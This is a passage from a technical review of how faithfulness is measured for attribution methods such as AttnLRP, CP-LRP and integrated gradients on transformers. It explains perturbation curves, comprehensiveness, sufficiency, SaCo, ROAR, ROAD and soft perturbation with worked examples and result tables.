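| 2 | thin, plot | −0.8 | superb, acting | 2.7 |
| 3 | thin | −0.7 | superb | 2.4 |
| 4 | none | 0.0 | none | 0.0 |
| Average | | −0.02 | | 1.98 |

The map's score is 1.98 − (−0.02) = 2.00. The least-first curve rises at the start because "thin" was evidence against a positive verdict.

A worse map might rank "acting" above "superb" and be otherwise the same. Removing "acting" first lowers the logit only to, say, 1.6, and the most-first average becomes 0.42. When the least relevant tokens are removed first, "acting" is the last word left, with a logit of perhaps 0.2, and the average falls to 1.54, so the score drops to 1.12.

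A random ranking has an expected $\Delta A$ of zero, because reversing a ranking swaps the two curves and flips the sign of $\Delta A$, and a random ranking is as likely as its reverse. A single curve has no such zero point, since the output falls when enough tokens are removed in any order, and this is a good reason to measure both curves.

The score is in units of the model's output, so a model with larger logits tends to produce larger areas. Researchers also record different outputs, such as logits, probabilities or accuracy. One can compare methods within an experiment, but a score of 6 on one model and 2 on another does not show that the map is better on the first.

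### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A related pair of measures, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses only a few points on each curve. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the top-ranked tokens are missing. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top-ranked tokens remain. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, compute them as

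$$\text{Comp}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k\in B}\Big[f(x)-f(x\setminus x_{:k\%})\Big],\qquad \text{Suff}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k\in B}\Big[f(x)-f(x_{:k\%})\Big]$$

where $x_{:k\%}$ is the top $k$ per cent of tokens and $B$ contains 5, 10, 20 and 50. Here $f$ is the model's confidence in its original prediction. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

The example above has too few tokens for those percentages, so we can use the top token and the top two instead. Removing them gives falls of 2.6 and 2.8, for a comprehensiveness of 2.7. Keeping only them gives falls of −0.4 and −0.7, for a sufficiency of −0.55. This is negative because these words alone give a stronger prediction of "positive" than the whole review does. Swapping "plot" and "thin" in the ranking would change neither number, and in general mistakes in the bottom half of the ranking affect neither measure.

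The names of these metrics are not consistent across papers. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, use "comprehensiveness" for the effect of removing the least important pixels, so for them a lower score is better. Lee and Millan Arias subtract the area under each whole curve from the area that the unaltered output would give, so their comprehensiveness minus their sufficiency is the area between the curves.

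Their results on a vision transformer also show why comprehensiveness should be compared with that of a random map. Integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, only slightly above the 0.88 for random scores, while AttnLRP had 1.78. The difference is clearer in the area between the curves, which was 1.46 for AttnLRP, 0.10 for integrated gradients and −0.02 for random scores.

### The 2024 benchmark for AttnLRP

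Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP and tested it with a perturbation benchmark. For images, they used ViT-B-16, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, and 3,200 random ImageNet photographs. For text, they used 4,000 random samples and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The Llama model predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles and, with one extra trained layer, the sentiment of IMDB film reviews. To remove a pixel or token, they set the pixel or the token's whole embedding to zero, then recorded the logit. They tested every method on the same samples.

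The comparison included SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and a version of Grad-CAM that weights the last layer's attention by its gradient. It also included AtMan, which suppresses the attention paid to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from sampled removals. Achtibat and colleagues ran KernelSHAP only on images because it requires so much computation.

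| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
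| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first in every column, and the standard errors (at most 0.05 for the first two columns and 0.15 for the last) are too small to explain its lead over the other published methods. On ImageNet, it beat the older form of CP-LRP by 3.66, but changing CP-LRP's rule for linear layers from epsilon to gamma recovers 3.53 of that, about 96%. The table therefore does not show that AttnLRP leads because it traces relevance through the attention weights. The pattern holds for two larger vision transformers. On ViT-L-16, the scores were 4.96 for CP-LRP with the epsilon rule, 6.97 with the gamma rule and 7.17 for AttnLRP. On ViT-L-32, they were 4.07, 5.99 and 6.06.

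Achtibat and colleagues also used the perturbation experiment itself to choose their combination of rules for images. They tuned SmoothGrad, AtMan and the rollout methods too, but a search over rules for each type of layer offers more freedom than tuning a single noise level. KernelSHAP may have been at a disadvantage because it gave one score to each of about 100 regions, whereas the test removed pixels, so it could not rank the pixels within a region.

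The language results are cleaner in this respect, since LRP used the epsilon rule throughout. AttnLRP's scores were 45% higher than CP-LRP's on IMDB and 39% higher on Wikipedia. Even here, only about half of the gain comes from attention. Llama's feed-forward blocks multiply the output of one linear layer by the output of another that has passed through an activation function. CP-LRP's original paper did not discuss such blocks, so Achtibat and colleagues extended it by treating the activated factor as a constant. They then introduced AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

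| Rules | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP everywhere | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP in attention only | 2.09 | 9.49 |
| AttnLRP in attention and feed-forward blocks | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Splitting relevance between the two factors of the feed-forward product therefore mattered about as much as splitting it between attention weights and values.

Among AttnLRP's rivals on Wikipedia, gradient-weighted rollout beat CP-LRP by almost 2 points, even without the feed-forward blocks. On ImageNet, the two scored nearly the same until CP-LRP used the gamma rule. AttnLRP's results therefore don't show that relevance propagation in general outperforms attention-based maps.

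The gap between the two curves hides how a method did on each one. On ImageNet, AtMan's least-first average was 6.27, not very far below AttnLRP's 7.67, but its most-first average was 5.57, against 1.48 for AttnLRP. SmoothGrad, which did no better than random overall, averaged about 3.6 on both curves. Removing the pixels that AtMan ranked highest thus did less damage than removing those that SmoothGrad ranked highest. One possible reason is that AtMan marks whole patches, and a few blank patches may disturb a vision transformer less than black pixels scattered over the entire picture.

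### Comparisons on newer models

The models in that benchmark are now old, and later papers have repeated the test on others. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* uses the same difference between areas, with logits as the output. LRP with AttnLRP's rules had the highest score on all three models, with 1.283 on a 410-million-parameter version of the language model Pythia, 0.945 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 5.140 on scGPT, a transformer for gene-activity data. The removed items were genes, so this is some evidence that AttnLRP's lead extends beyond film reviews and encyclopedia articles.

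AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP is less certain. You et al. point out that CP-LRP matches leave-one-out effects better than AttnLRP does, despite its lower perturbation scores, so which method is preferable depends on whether tokens are removed together or one at a time.

*Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that AttnLRP omits the relevance of position encodings, which give the model each token's place in the sequence. It adds rules for these and compares the results by the area under the activation curve, where higher is better. For Llama 2 on IMDB, the area in the "generation" version of the test rose from 0.779 to 0.796. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on next-word prediction.

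These gains are small. In a more interesting ablation, a map made only from positional relevance scored 0.771, 0.374 and 0.557 on the same three tasks, almost the same as AttnLRP, which ignores positional relevance. *Revisiting LRP* takes this to mean that position carries much of the signal, but the scores alone could also mean that the test does not distinguish well between maps that draw on different parts of the computation.

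Its results for DeiT, a family of vision transformers, depend on whether the least or most relevant tokens are removed first. Adding positional relevance to AttnLRP improved the least-first curve in all six comparisons (three model sizes, each with the predicted and the correct class). On the most-first curve, AttnLRP without it did better in three of the six.

Two image papers from 2026 put newer methods ahead of LRP. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) masks the 196 patches of an image one by one and reports these areas between the curves:

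| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| LRP | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AGCAM | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 |

BiCAM is the paper's own method, and AGCAM is an earlier one that combines attention with gradients. BiCAM outperformed LRP, but the label "LRP" doesn't identify which rules were used. This matters because the epsilon and gamma rules give very different results on images. On ImageNet, BiCAM's lead over AGCAM comes entirely from the curve for removing the least relevant patches first. AGCAM was slightly better at finding the patches whose removal hurts performance most.

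*DAVE* (2026) includes AttnLRP in its comparison and reports that its own maps, built by decomposing the gradients of a vision transformer, give the flattest curves in a deletion test. However, the test removes pixels only from least to most important. A flat curve therefore shows that a map is good at finding pixels the model doesn't need. It is weaker evidence about the highest-ranked pixels, which are usually the ones a user looks at.

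For language models, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, propose a method that sends a vector for the target token backward through the network. It is a near relative of AttnLRP and borrows its treatment of the softmax. They tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with two measures modelled on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Disruption is the probability of the correct token after the top-ranked tokens have gone (lower is better), and recovery is its probability when only those tokens remain (higher is better). Subtracting disruption from recovery gives a total:

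| Method | Factual sentences | Questions on a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The comparison left out AttnLRP and CP-LRP, so it doesn't show whether the new method improves on them. It does show that plain attention weights, which few researchers now defend as explanations, can be hard to beat on this kind of test. Last-layer attention had better disruption than the new method on the factual sentences (5.26 against 5.79), and mean attention did on the passages (17.06 against 17.73). The new method leads on both tasks because of its recovery scores.

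These experiments do not establish a current ranking. The papers differ in which methods they compare, which output they measure, the order in which they remove tokens and what they replace them with. The replacement alone can change the results. With black pixels, integrated gradients reached a quarter of AttnLRP's score on ViT-B-16. Lee and Millan Arias used blurred patches, four at a time, and it reached about a fifteenth.

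### Whether score sizes match effect sizes

The perturbation curves depend only on the order of the scores. In the four-token example, scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same result as 2.2, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.8, although a reader would draw different conclusions from the two heatmaps. Wu and colleagues add that cumulative removal mixes up the effects of different parts. When the evaluator removes the last tenth of an image, the other nine tenths are already gone, so the curve shows little about what that tenth contributed to the intact picture.

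Their alternative, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient or SaCo, sorts the pixels by score and divides them into $K$ groups of equal size, usually ten. The score $s_i$ of a group is the sum over its pixels. The evaluator replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaves the rest intact, and records the fall $d_i$ in the probability of the predicted class. Then every pair of groups counts for or against the map, with a weight equal to the gap between their scores:

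$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|},\qquad \sigma_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } d_i\ge d_j\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Group 1 has the highest scores, so $s_i\ge s_j$ whenever $i<j$. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, and its expected value is 0 for random scores.

For example, suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10 respectively. The map orders groups 1 and 2 correctly (+3), and groups 1 and 3 (+5), but orders groups 2 and 3 incorrectly (−2). The coefficient is therefore (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. If the scores were 6, 1.5 and 1, the map would make the same ordering mistake, but the scores of groups 2 and 3 would differ by only 0.5, so the coefficient would rise to 0.9.

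This improves on ranking alone, but it does not check whether the scores are proportional to the effects. The formula uses the falls $d_i$ only to determine which is larger. If the three removals had lowered the probability by 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, both maps would get a perfect 1, even though one group has at least four times the score of another with nearly the same effect.

Wu and colleagues applied the coefficient to ten methods on three vision transformers. Most methods that propagate relevance all the way to the input did very badly. With ten groups on ImageNet, an early form of LRP scored 0.012 and CP-LRP 0.016, barely different from random. With twenty groups, CP-LRP fell to −0.020. Partial LRP, which stops after computing relevance for attention heads, scored 0.307. The hybrid of relevance, gradients and rollout from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* scored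 0.390. Its simplified successor, which uses raw attention weights in place of relevance, scored highest, at 0.456. Chefer and colleagues had found the two versions almost equal on removal curves, but by this measure the LRP component was harmful.

CP-LRP is close to worthless in this test, but in the 2024 benchmark its epsilon version was nearly level with gradient-weighted rollout, scoring 2.53 on ViT-B-16 against 2.60. The experiments differ in the stand-in, the output and the size of the removed groups, and it is not clear which difference explains the discrepancy. Noise could also contribute. If a noisy map scatters each tenth of the pixels over the whole picture, removing any tenth will do similar damage, and comparisons between groups will come out almost at random. In that case the gamma rule might help, but Wu and colleagues did not test AttnLRP, so its coefficient is unknown.

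They also used the coefficient to criticise existing measures. On some of these, random maps matched or outperformed partial LRP and the hybrid. For one photograph of a linnet, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 whether the ranking came from the hybrid, came from raw attention or was random, and removing more pixels changed little. Integrated gradients ranked best on three measures that remove the most relevant pixels first, but worst on the one that starts with the least relevant.

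All four measures use a single direction of removal. The area between two curves is less open to the objection, since a random map can do well on it only by luck. The contradictory results for integrated gradients are a reason to combine both directions.

Later work uses the coefficient as one of several measures. In *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) modified the hybrid's simplified successor and tested the change on chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural images. The coefficient improved by 10.5% to 34.8%, but a removal-curve measure improved by only 1.8% to 10.8%.

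### Whether the signs are right

Adding 10 to every score in a map doesn't change its perturbation curves or its salience-guided coefficient, because the order of the scores and the gaps between them stay the same. Neither test can therefore detect that, in the four-token example, this shift would turn "thin" from evidence against a positive verdict into evidence for it.

Liu and colleagues designed the faithfulness violation test for such errors. The evaluator takes the token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removes it alone, and records the change in the model's confidence in its prediction $\hat y$:

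$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y},\qquad \text{violation if } w(x^*)\cdot\Delta C<0$$

where $w(x^*)$ is the token's score. A positive score should go with a fall in confidence, and a negative score with a rise. In the example, "superb" has the largest score, +2.2, and its removal lowers the logit by 2.6, so the map passes. The violation rate is the share of inputs on which a map fails. To reduce the influence of any one removal method, Liu and colleagues averaged over three: deleting the token, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token or, for an image region, a zero vector.

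They applied the test to VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images. The table lists their results next to the coefficients from Wu and colleagues, which come from different models and images.

| Method | Violation rate (lower is better) | Salience-guided coefficient (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.468 | 0 (expected) |
| Gradient times input | 0.501 | – |
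| Raw attention | 0.454 | 0.184 |
| Attention rollout | 0.434 | 0.245 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.419 | 0.165 |
| Partial LRP | 0.461 | 0.307 |
| Hybrid of LRP, gradients and rollout | 0.265 | 0.390 |
| Successor without LRP | 0.212 | 0.456 |

Partial LRP is the clearest case of a map that ranks regions well but gets their signs wrong. Its comprehensiveness was 0.148, about five times the 0.028 of random scores, so it found influential regions. But it was wrong about the direction of their influence almost as often as random scores were. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness could not have revealed this. Liu and colleagues found that inputs with many violations and inputs with none had nearly the same scores on the existing measures.

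Gradients seem to supply most of the missing information about direction. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures, raw attention had a violation rate of 0.40. Multiplying it by the sign of the gradient lowered the rate to 0.27, and multiplying it by the full gradient lowered it to 0.06. But gradients alone are not enough. Gradient times input had a violation rate of 0.121 on older, shallower attention models but was no better than chance on the two transformers. In a separate experiment, violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, which is a reason for caution about maps of much deeper networks.

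The test covers one token per input, so it is a weak check on counterevidence in the rest of the map. The hybrid and its successor discard negative values, yet they have the lowest violation rates in the table. They pass whenever their top region supports the prediction. In the four-token example, a map that gave "thin" +0.8 instead of −0.8 would also pass, because "superb" would still have the largest score. Liu and colleagues did not include CP-LRP or AttnLRP, whose negative scores are supposed to be an advantage over the hybrid. Testing that advantage would require removing the tokens with negative scores one at a time and checking whether the model's confidence rises.

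## How the removal step affects the scores

When an evaluator blanks out a token and the model's output falls, the drop may come from the loss of evidence the model was using, or from an input unlike anything in its training data. A perturbation curve combines the two effects, so the score depends on the removal method as well as the attribution map.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier that correctly classifies 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained the same architecture from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels evidently held most of the necessary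 information, so the original model failed largely because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

### The choice of replacement

An evaluator has to put something in the place of a missing patch, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give this example for LRP, integrated gradients and saliency (the absolute size of the gradient):

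| Replacement | Removed first | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from another training image | Most relevant | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |
| Pixels from another training image | Least relevant | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Filling by an image generator | Most relevant | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Filling by an image generator | Least relevant | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

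With the order of removal fixed, changing the replacement alone moves integrated gradients from first place to last, or from last to first.

Blücher and colleagues combined five ways to fill in removed regions, four region sizes and two trained versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups. With each set-up, they ranked six attribution methods and random scores on 100 ImageNet pictures. Removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. Anyone promoting a method could pick a set-up in which it ranks first. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* does this deliberately by changing settings that seem harmless, which greatly changes the results on several datasets. It recommends ranking methods across many settings instead of one.

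Much of the disagreement has a simple source. Let $b$ be the average probability of the original class while random regions disappear. If a replacement confuses the model badly, $b$ might be 0.1. The most-first curve of even a perfect map can then average only 0.1 less than that of random scores, so all the methods crowd together and small accidents decide their order. If the replacement is gentle and $b$ is 0.8, the least-first curves have the same problem, because they can rise only 0.2 above random. Writing $L$ and $M$ for the average outputs along the least-first and most-first curves, the two gains over random add up to

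$$(L-b)+(b-M)=L-M$$

and $b$ cancels. This is the area between the curves, the score that Achtibat and colleagues used in their benchmark. With it, Blücher and colleagues got only 7 different rankings from the 40 set-ups, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring or low-ranked methods. For LRP, the variance of the score across set-ups was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate gains.

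The algebra does not guarantee this stability, since $L$ and $M$ both still depend on the replacement, but the experiment gives good reason to measure both curves. It is weaker evidence about which method is best on transformers, because both models used for the rankings were convolutional. Forty set-ups can also produce the same wrong ranking if they share a bias.

With a vision transformer, a patch can also be removed by leaving its token out of the sequence. Blücher and colleagues found that a vision transformer's confidence fell at nearly the same rate, and its internal activations were similar, whether they omitted patches or filled them in with an image generator. They take this as an argument for generated fillings, which take a lot of computation, but it also supports omitting the patches when the model allows it.

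Realistic fillings do not make the scores fully reliable. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled removed pixels from their surroundings, and integrated gradients still produced by far the steepest initial fall, followed by a plateau. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool a model, and notes that LRP did not encounter them. A steep initial fall may therefore mean that a map highlights pixels where small changes fool the model, which are not necessarily the pixels the model normally uses as evidence.

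### Retraining on the altered inputs

Hooker and colleagues' own remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The evaluator computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels in each, and trains a new model from scratch on the modified images. If the new model does badly, the pixels ranked highest must have carried information. Unfamiliarity with the replaced pixels can no longer explain the drop in performance, because the new model was trained on images that contain them.

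One experiment compared feature removal with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. It used the worst possible ranking, which put the informative features last. Without retraining, removing uninformative features lowered accuracy early, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features (75%) had been removed.

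Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that blocks negative signals) are popular methods, but all three did worse than random scores on three collections of photographs, regardless of the share of pixels removed. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, which combine maps from noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

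The most obvious drawback of retraining is that the evaluator no longer tests the model that produced the map. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and the original model relies only on "superb". A correct map ranks "superb" first, but a model retrained without that word can learn to use "excellent" instead, so accuracy hardly changes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and recommend testing with several different shares of the input removed to detect it.

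Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that the shape of the removed region can reveal an image's class. If a map accurately marks a dog and the evaluator paints those pixels grey, a retrained model can recognise the dog from the shape of the grey area. They trained a classifier on only the shapes of the removed regions for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a classifier that saw the full pictures. A low ROAR score may therefore mean that a map outlined the object well.

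Their solution is to make the hole hard to see. They fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (one sixth for each direct neighbour, one twelfth for each diagonal one) and add a little noise. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, this gives a system of equations, which a computer solves quickly. The table shows how well rankings of eight attribution methods agreed, measured by rank correlation:

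| Rankings compared | Average colour | Neighbour-based filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most first and least first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most first and least first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Once the holes are hard to see, retraining hardly changes the ranking, so Rong and colleagues drop it and call the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with over an hour for ROAR. ROAD is still in use, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to check that its results do not come from information leaked by the shapes of the holes. The original comparison does not show how LRP would perform, because all eight methods tested were variants of integrated gradients and guided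 backpropagation.

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) keep the training but make it independent of the attribution maps. They fine-tune a model once on ImageNet, with one randomly chosen patch blanked out in half of the images. The patch's position is unrelated to the class, and the same fine-tuned model is used for every attribution method. To score a map, the evaluator blanks out each of 16 large patches in turn and computes the rank correlation between the resulting drops in the logit and the map's total attribution for each patch.

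After this training, the choice of replacement hardly affects how the methods rank. The ranking with zeros correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for random noise and at 0.96 with the ranking for blurred patches. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the hybrid of LRP, gradients and rollout tied for first with a version of integrated gradients, while attention rollout ranked in the middle. This is the best result for a method with an LRP component in any test that trains the model on gaps, though Chefer and colleagues found that the LRP part contributes little to the hybrid. Hesse and colleagues did not test CP-LRP or AttnLRP.

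Fine-tuning also changes the model, but apparently not by much. The ViT's accuracy on intact pictures rose from 81.43% to 82.74%. For ResNet-50, the probability of the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between two architectures. The larger limitation is that the test removes only one patch at a time, so it misses evidence that the model can still find in another patch.

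### Soft perturbation

Text has no equivalent of averaging neighbouring pixels. Deleting a word may leave an ungrammatical sentence, and a plausible substitute can bring in new evidence. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried a softer removal that usually takes away only part of each token's embedding. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps each entry of its embedding with probability 0.8, and the other entries become zero. The sizes of the scores therefore matter as well as their order.

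To see whether this improved the test, they compared maps from five attribution methods with random scores on four text tasks. The real map scored higher in 53% of comparisons on soft comprehensiveness and 46% on soft sufficiency, compared with 39% and 35% on the ordinary versions of those metrics. They count this as an improvement, though the real map still scored higher in fewer than half of the soft sufficiency comparisons.

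Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted the soft scores to language models that generate text. They found the probability of one particular next token too sensitive. The adapted scores therefore use the change in the model's probabilities over the entire vocabulary. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, set out the calculation. Let $D$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original and the altered input, and $D_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

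$$\text{Soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\,D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{Soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Token $i$, with score $s_i$, stays with probability $s_i$ for $D_{\text{keep}}$ and $1-s_i$ for $D_{\text{remove}}$. Higher is better on both, whereas in the older definition a good map has low sufficiency. Huang and Chan also keep or zero each embedding as a whole, so each sample is an ordinary text with blanked-out tokens, and removal is soft only on average over many samples.

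The flaw is that a map with high scores everywhere keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan measured this on IMDB film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
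| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Value Zeroing sets a token's value vectors to zero and measures the effect. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a neutral input, and Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's combination of gradients and attention. Random scores did better than every established method on sufficiency because they kept about 80 words, while the gradient methods kept about 20. This difference may also explain why real maps so often did worse than random ones in the 2023 comparison. The bias is harder to see in the comprehensiveness column, where random scores got only 0.005 even though they removed about 80 words.

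### Keeping the same share of every input

Huang and Chan correct the flaw by choosing a target share $\pi$ and raising all the scores of a map to a power $\alpha$ that makes their average equal to it:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. A power below 1 raises scores that lie between 0 and 1, and a power above 1 lowers them. Here are two invented maps for "Thin plot, superb acting" with a target of one half. Map A ranks the words sensibly and map B does not.

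| Token | Map A | A with $\alpha=0.5$ | Map B | B with $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| acting | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| plot | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| thin | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Expected tokens kept | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Before the correction, map B keeps more than twice as many words as map A and may get the higher sufficiency for that reason alone. Afterwards both keep two words on average, but A keeps "superb" 90% of the time and B only 36%.

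The correction keeps the ranking but changes the proportions. In Map A, the score for "superb" was originally nine times the score for "plot", and after the correction it is three times. The test therefore evaluates a rescaled version of the map a user would see.

Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured the area under the resulting curve. They used five datasets and two language models, Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Random scores dropped to last place on average sufficiency for both models, as they should. No method dominated, and apart from random scores and ReAGent (Zhao and Shan's method, which replaces words with another model's guesses), the averages were within 0.02 of each other on each model.

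ReAGent ranked second to last on sufficiency for both models, although Zhao and Shan had reported that it was consistently more faithful than seven other methods under the uncorrected scores. The correction may not be the only reason for the difference, because Huang and Chan ran ReAGent with reduced settings to save computation.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness for both models, but the lead is fragile. On the first model it averaged 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT, but DeepLIFT would be slightly ahead without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. On the second model the lead was only 0.520 against 0.517. Huang and Chan also used these same scores to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model. Random attributions had a higher average than three of the eight real methods on the first model.

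The methods beat random scores mostly when more than half of the input was kept. On short review sentences with Llama, most methods beat random on sufficiency only for targets between about 0.5 and 0.65, and some did so on comprehensiveness from about 0.6 upwards. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need context to do the task at all, or that the maps put the top words in the wrong order. A text with most of its embeddings set to zero may also be too strange for the test to separate good maps from bad ones. On BoolQ, with one model, even random removal gave an average comprehensiveness of 1.89. A value above 1 means that blanking out part of the input changed the output more than blanking out all of it, which is hard to explain as a loss of evidence. Huang and Chan concede that zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text.

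Neither they nor the two earlier papers on soft perturbation tested any LRP variant. Soft perturbation requires scores between 0 and 1, but LRP scores can be negative, so anyone testing LRP would have to decide whether a word that counts strongly against the prediction should have a high or low probability of staying.

### Recomputed and frozen attention

In a transformer, removing a token also changes how the remaining tokens attend to each other. Huang and Chan therefore define two protocols, dynamic routing and fixed routing. Under dynamic routing, which they use for their main results, the model recomputes its attention weights from the altered input. Under fixed routing, the evaluator stores all the attention weights from a run on the original text and reuses them for every altered version, so the output changes mainly because the removed token's values are missing.

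Suppose the evaluator removes "capital" in the earlier example, where a head attends to "Paris" because of "capital". If the model recomputes its attention, the head may attend to other words and lose the information from "Paris" too. If the evaluator freezes attention, the head still reads from "Paris", and the measured effect includes only what "capital" contributed through its own values. Both results are correct, but they describe different interventions.

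Whether attention is recomputed or frozen affects the rankings. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models with recomputed attention, but with frozen attention it ranked seventh of nine on one model and first on the other. Gradient times input, saliency and DeepLIFT did well on sufficiency when attention was frozen, which Huang and Chan attribute to these methods' use of gradients at the input. Freezing has its own artefacts, since it combines attention weights from one text with the contents of another, which the model never does by itself. On short review sentences, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 1.03 on one of the models, higher than six of the eight real methods.

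Whether the model recomputes its attention weights after removal could well determine which of CP-LRP and AttnLRP scores higher. CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed, so its scores correspond most closely to removal with frozen attention. AttnLRP propagates relevance to the queries and keys, and removal can test that relevance only if the model recomputes the weights.

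## Comparing maps with leave-one-out effects

A leave-one-out score is the change in the model's output when a single token or patch is missing and everything else stays in place. For part $i$ of an input $x$,

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that part. A positive score means that the part supported the output. To test an attribution map, the evaluator computes this score for every token and correlates the results with the map. The correlation depends on the relative sizes of the map's scores as well as their order, although it still ignores a constant shift.

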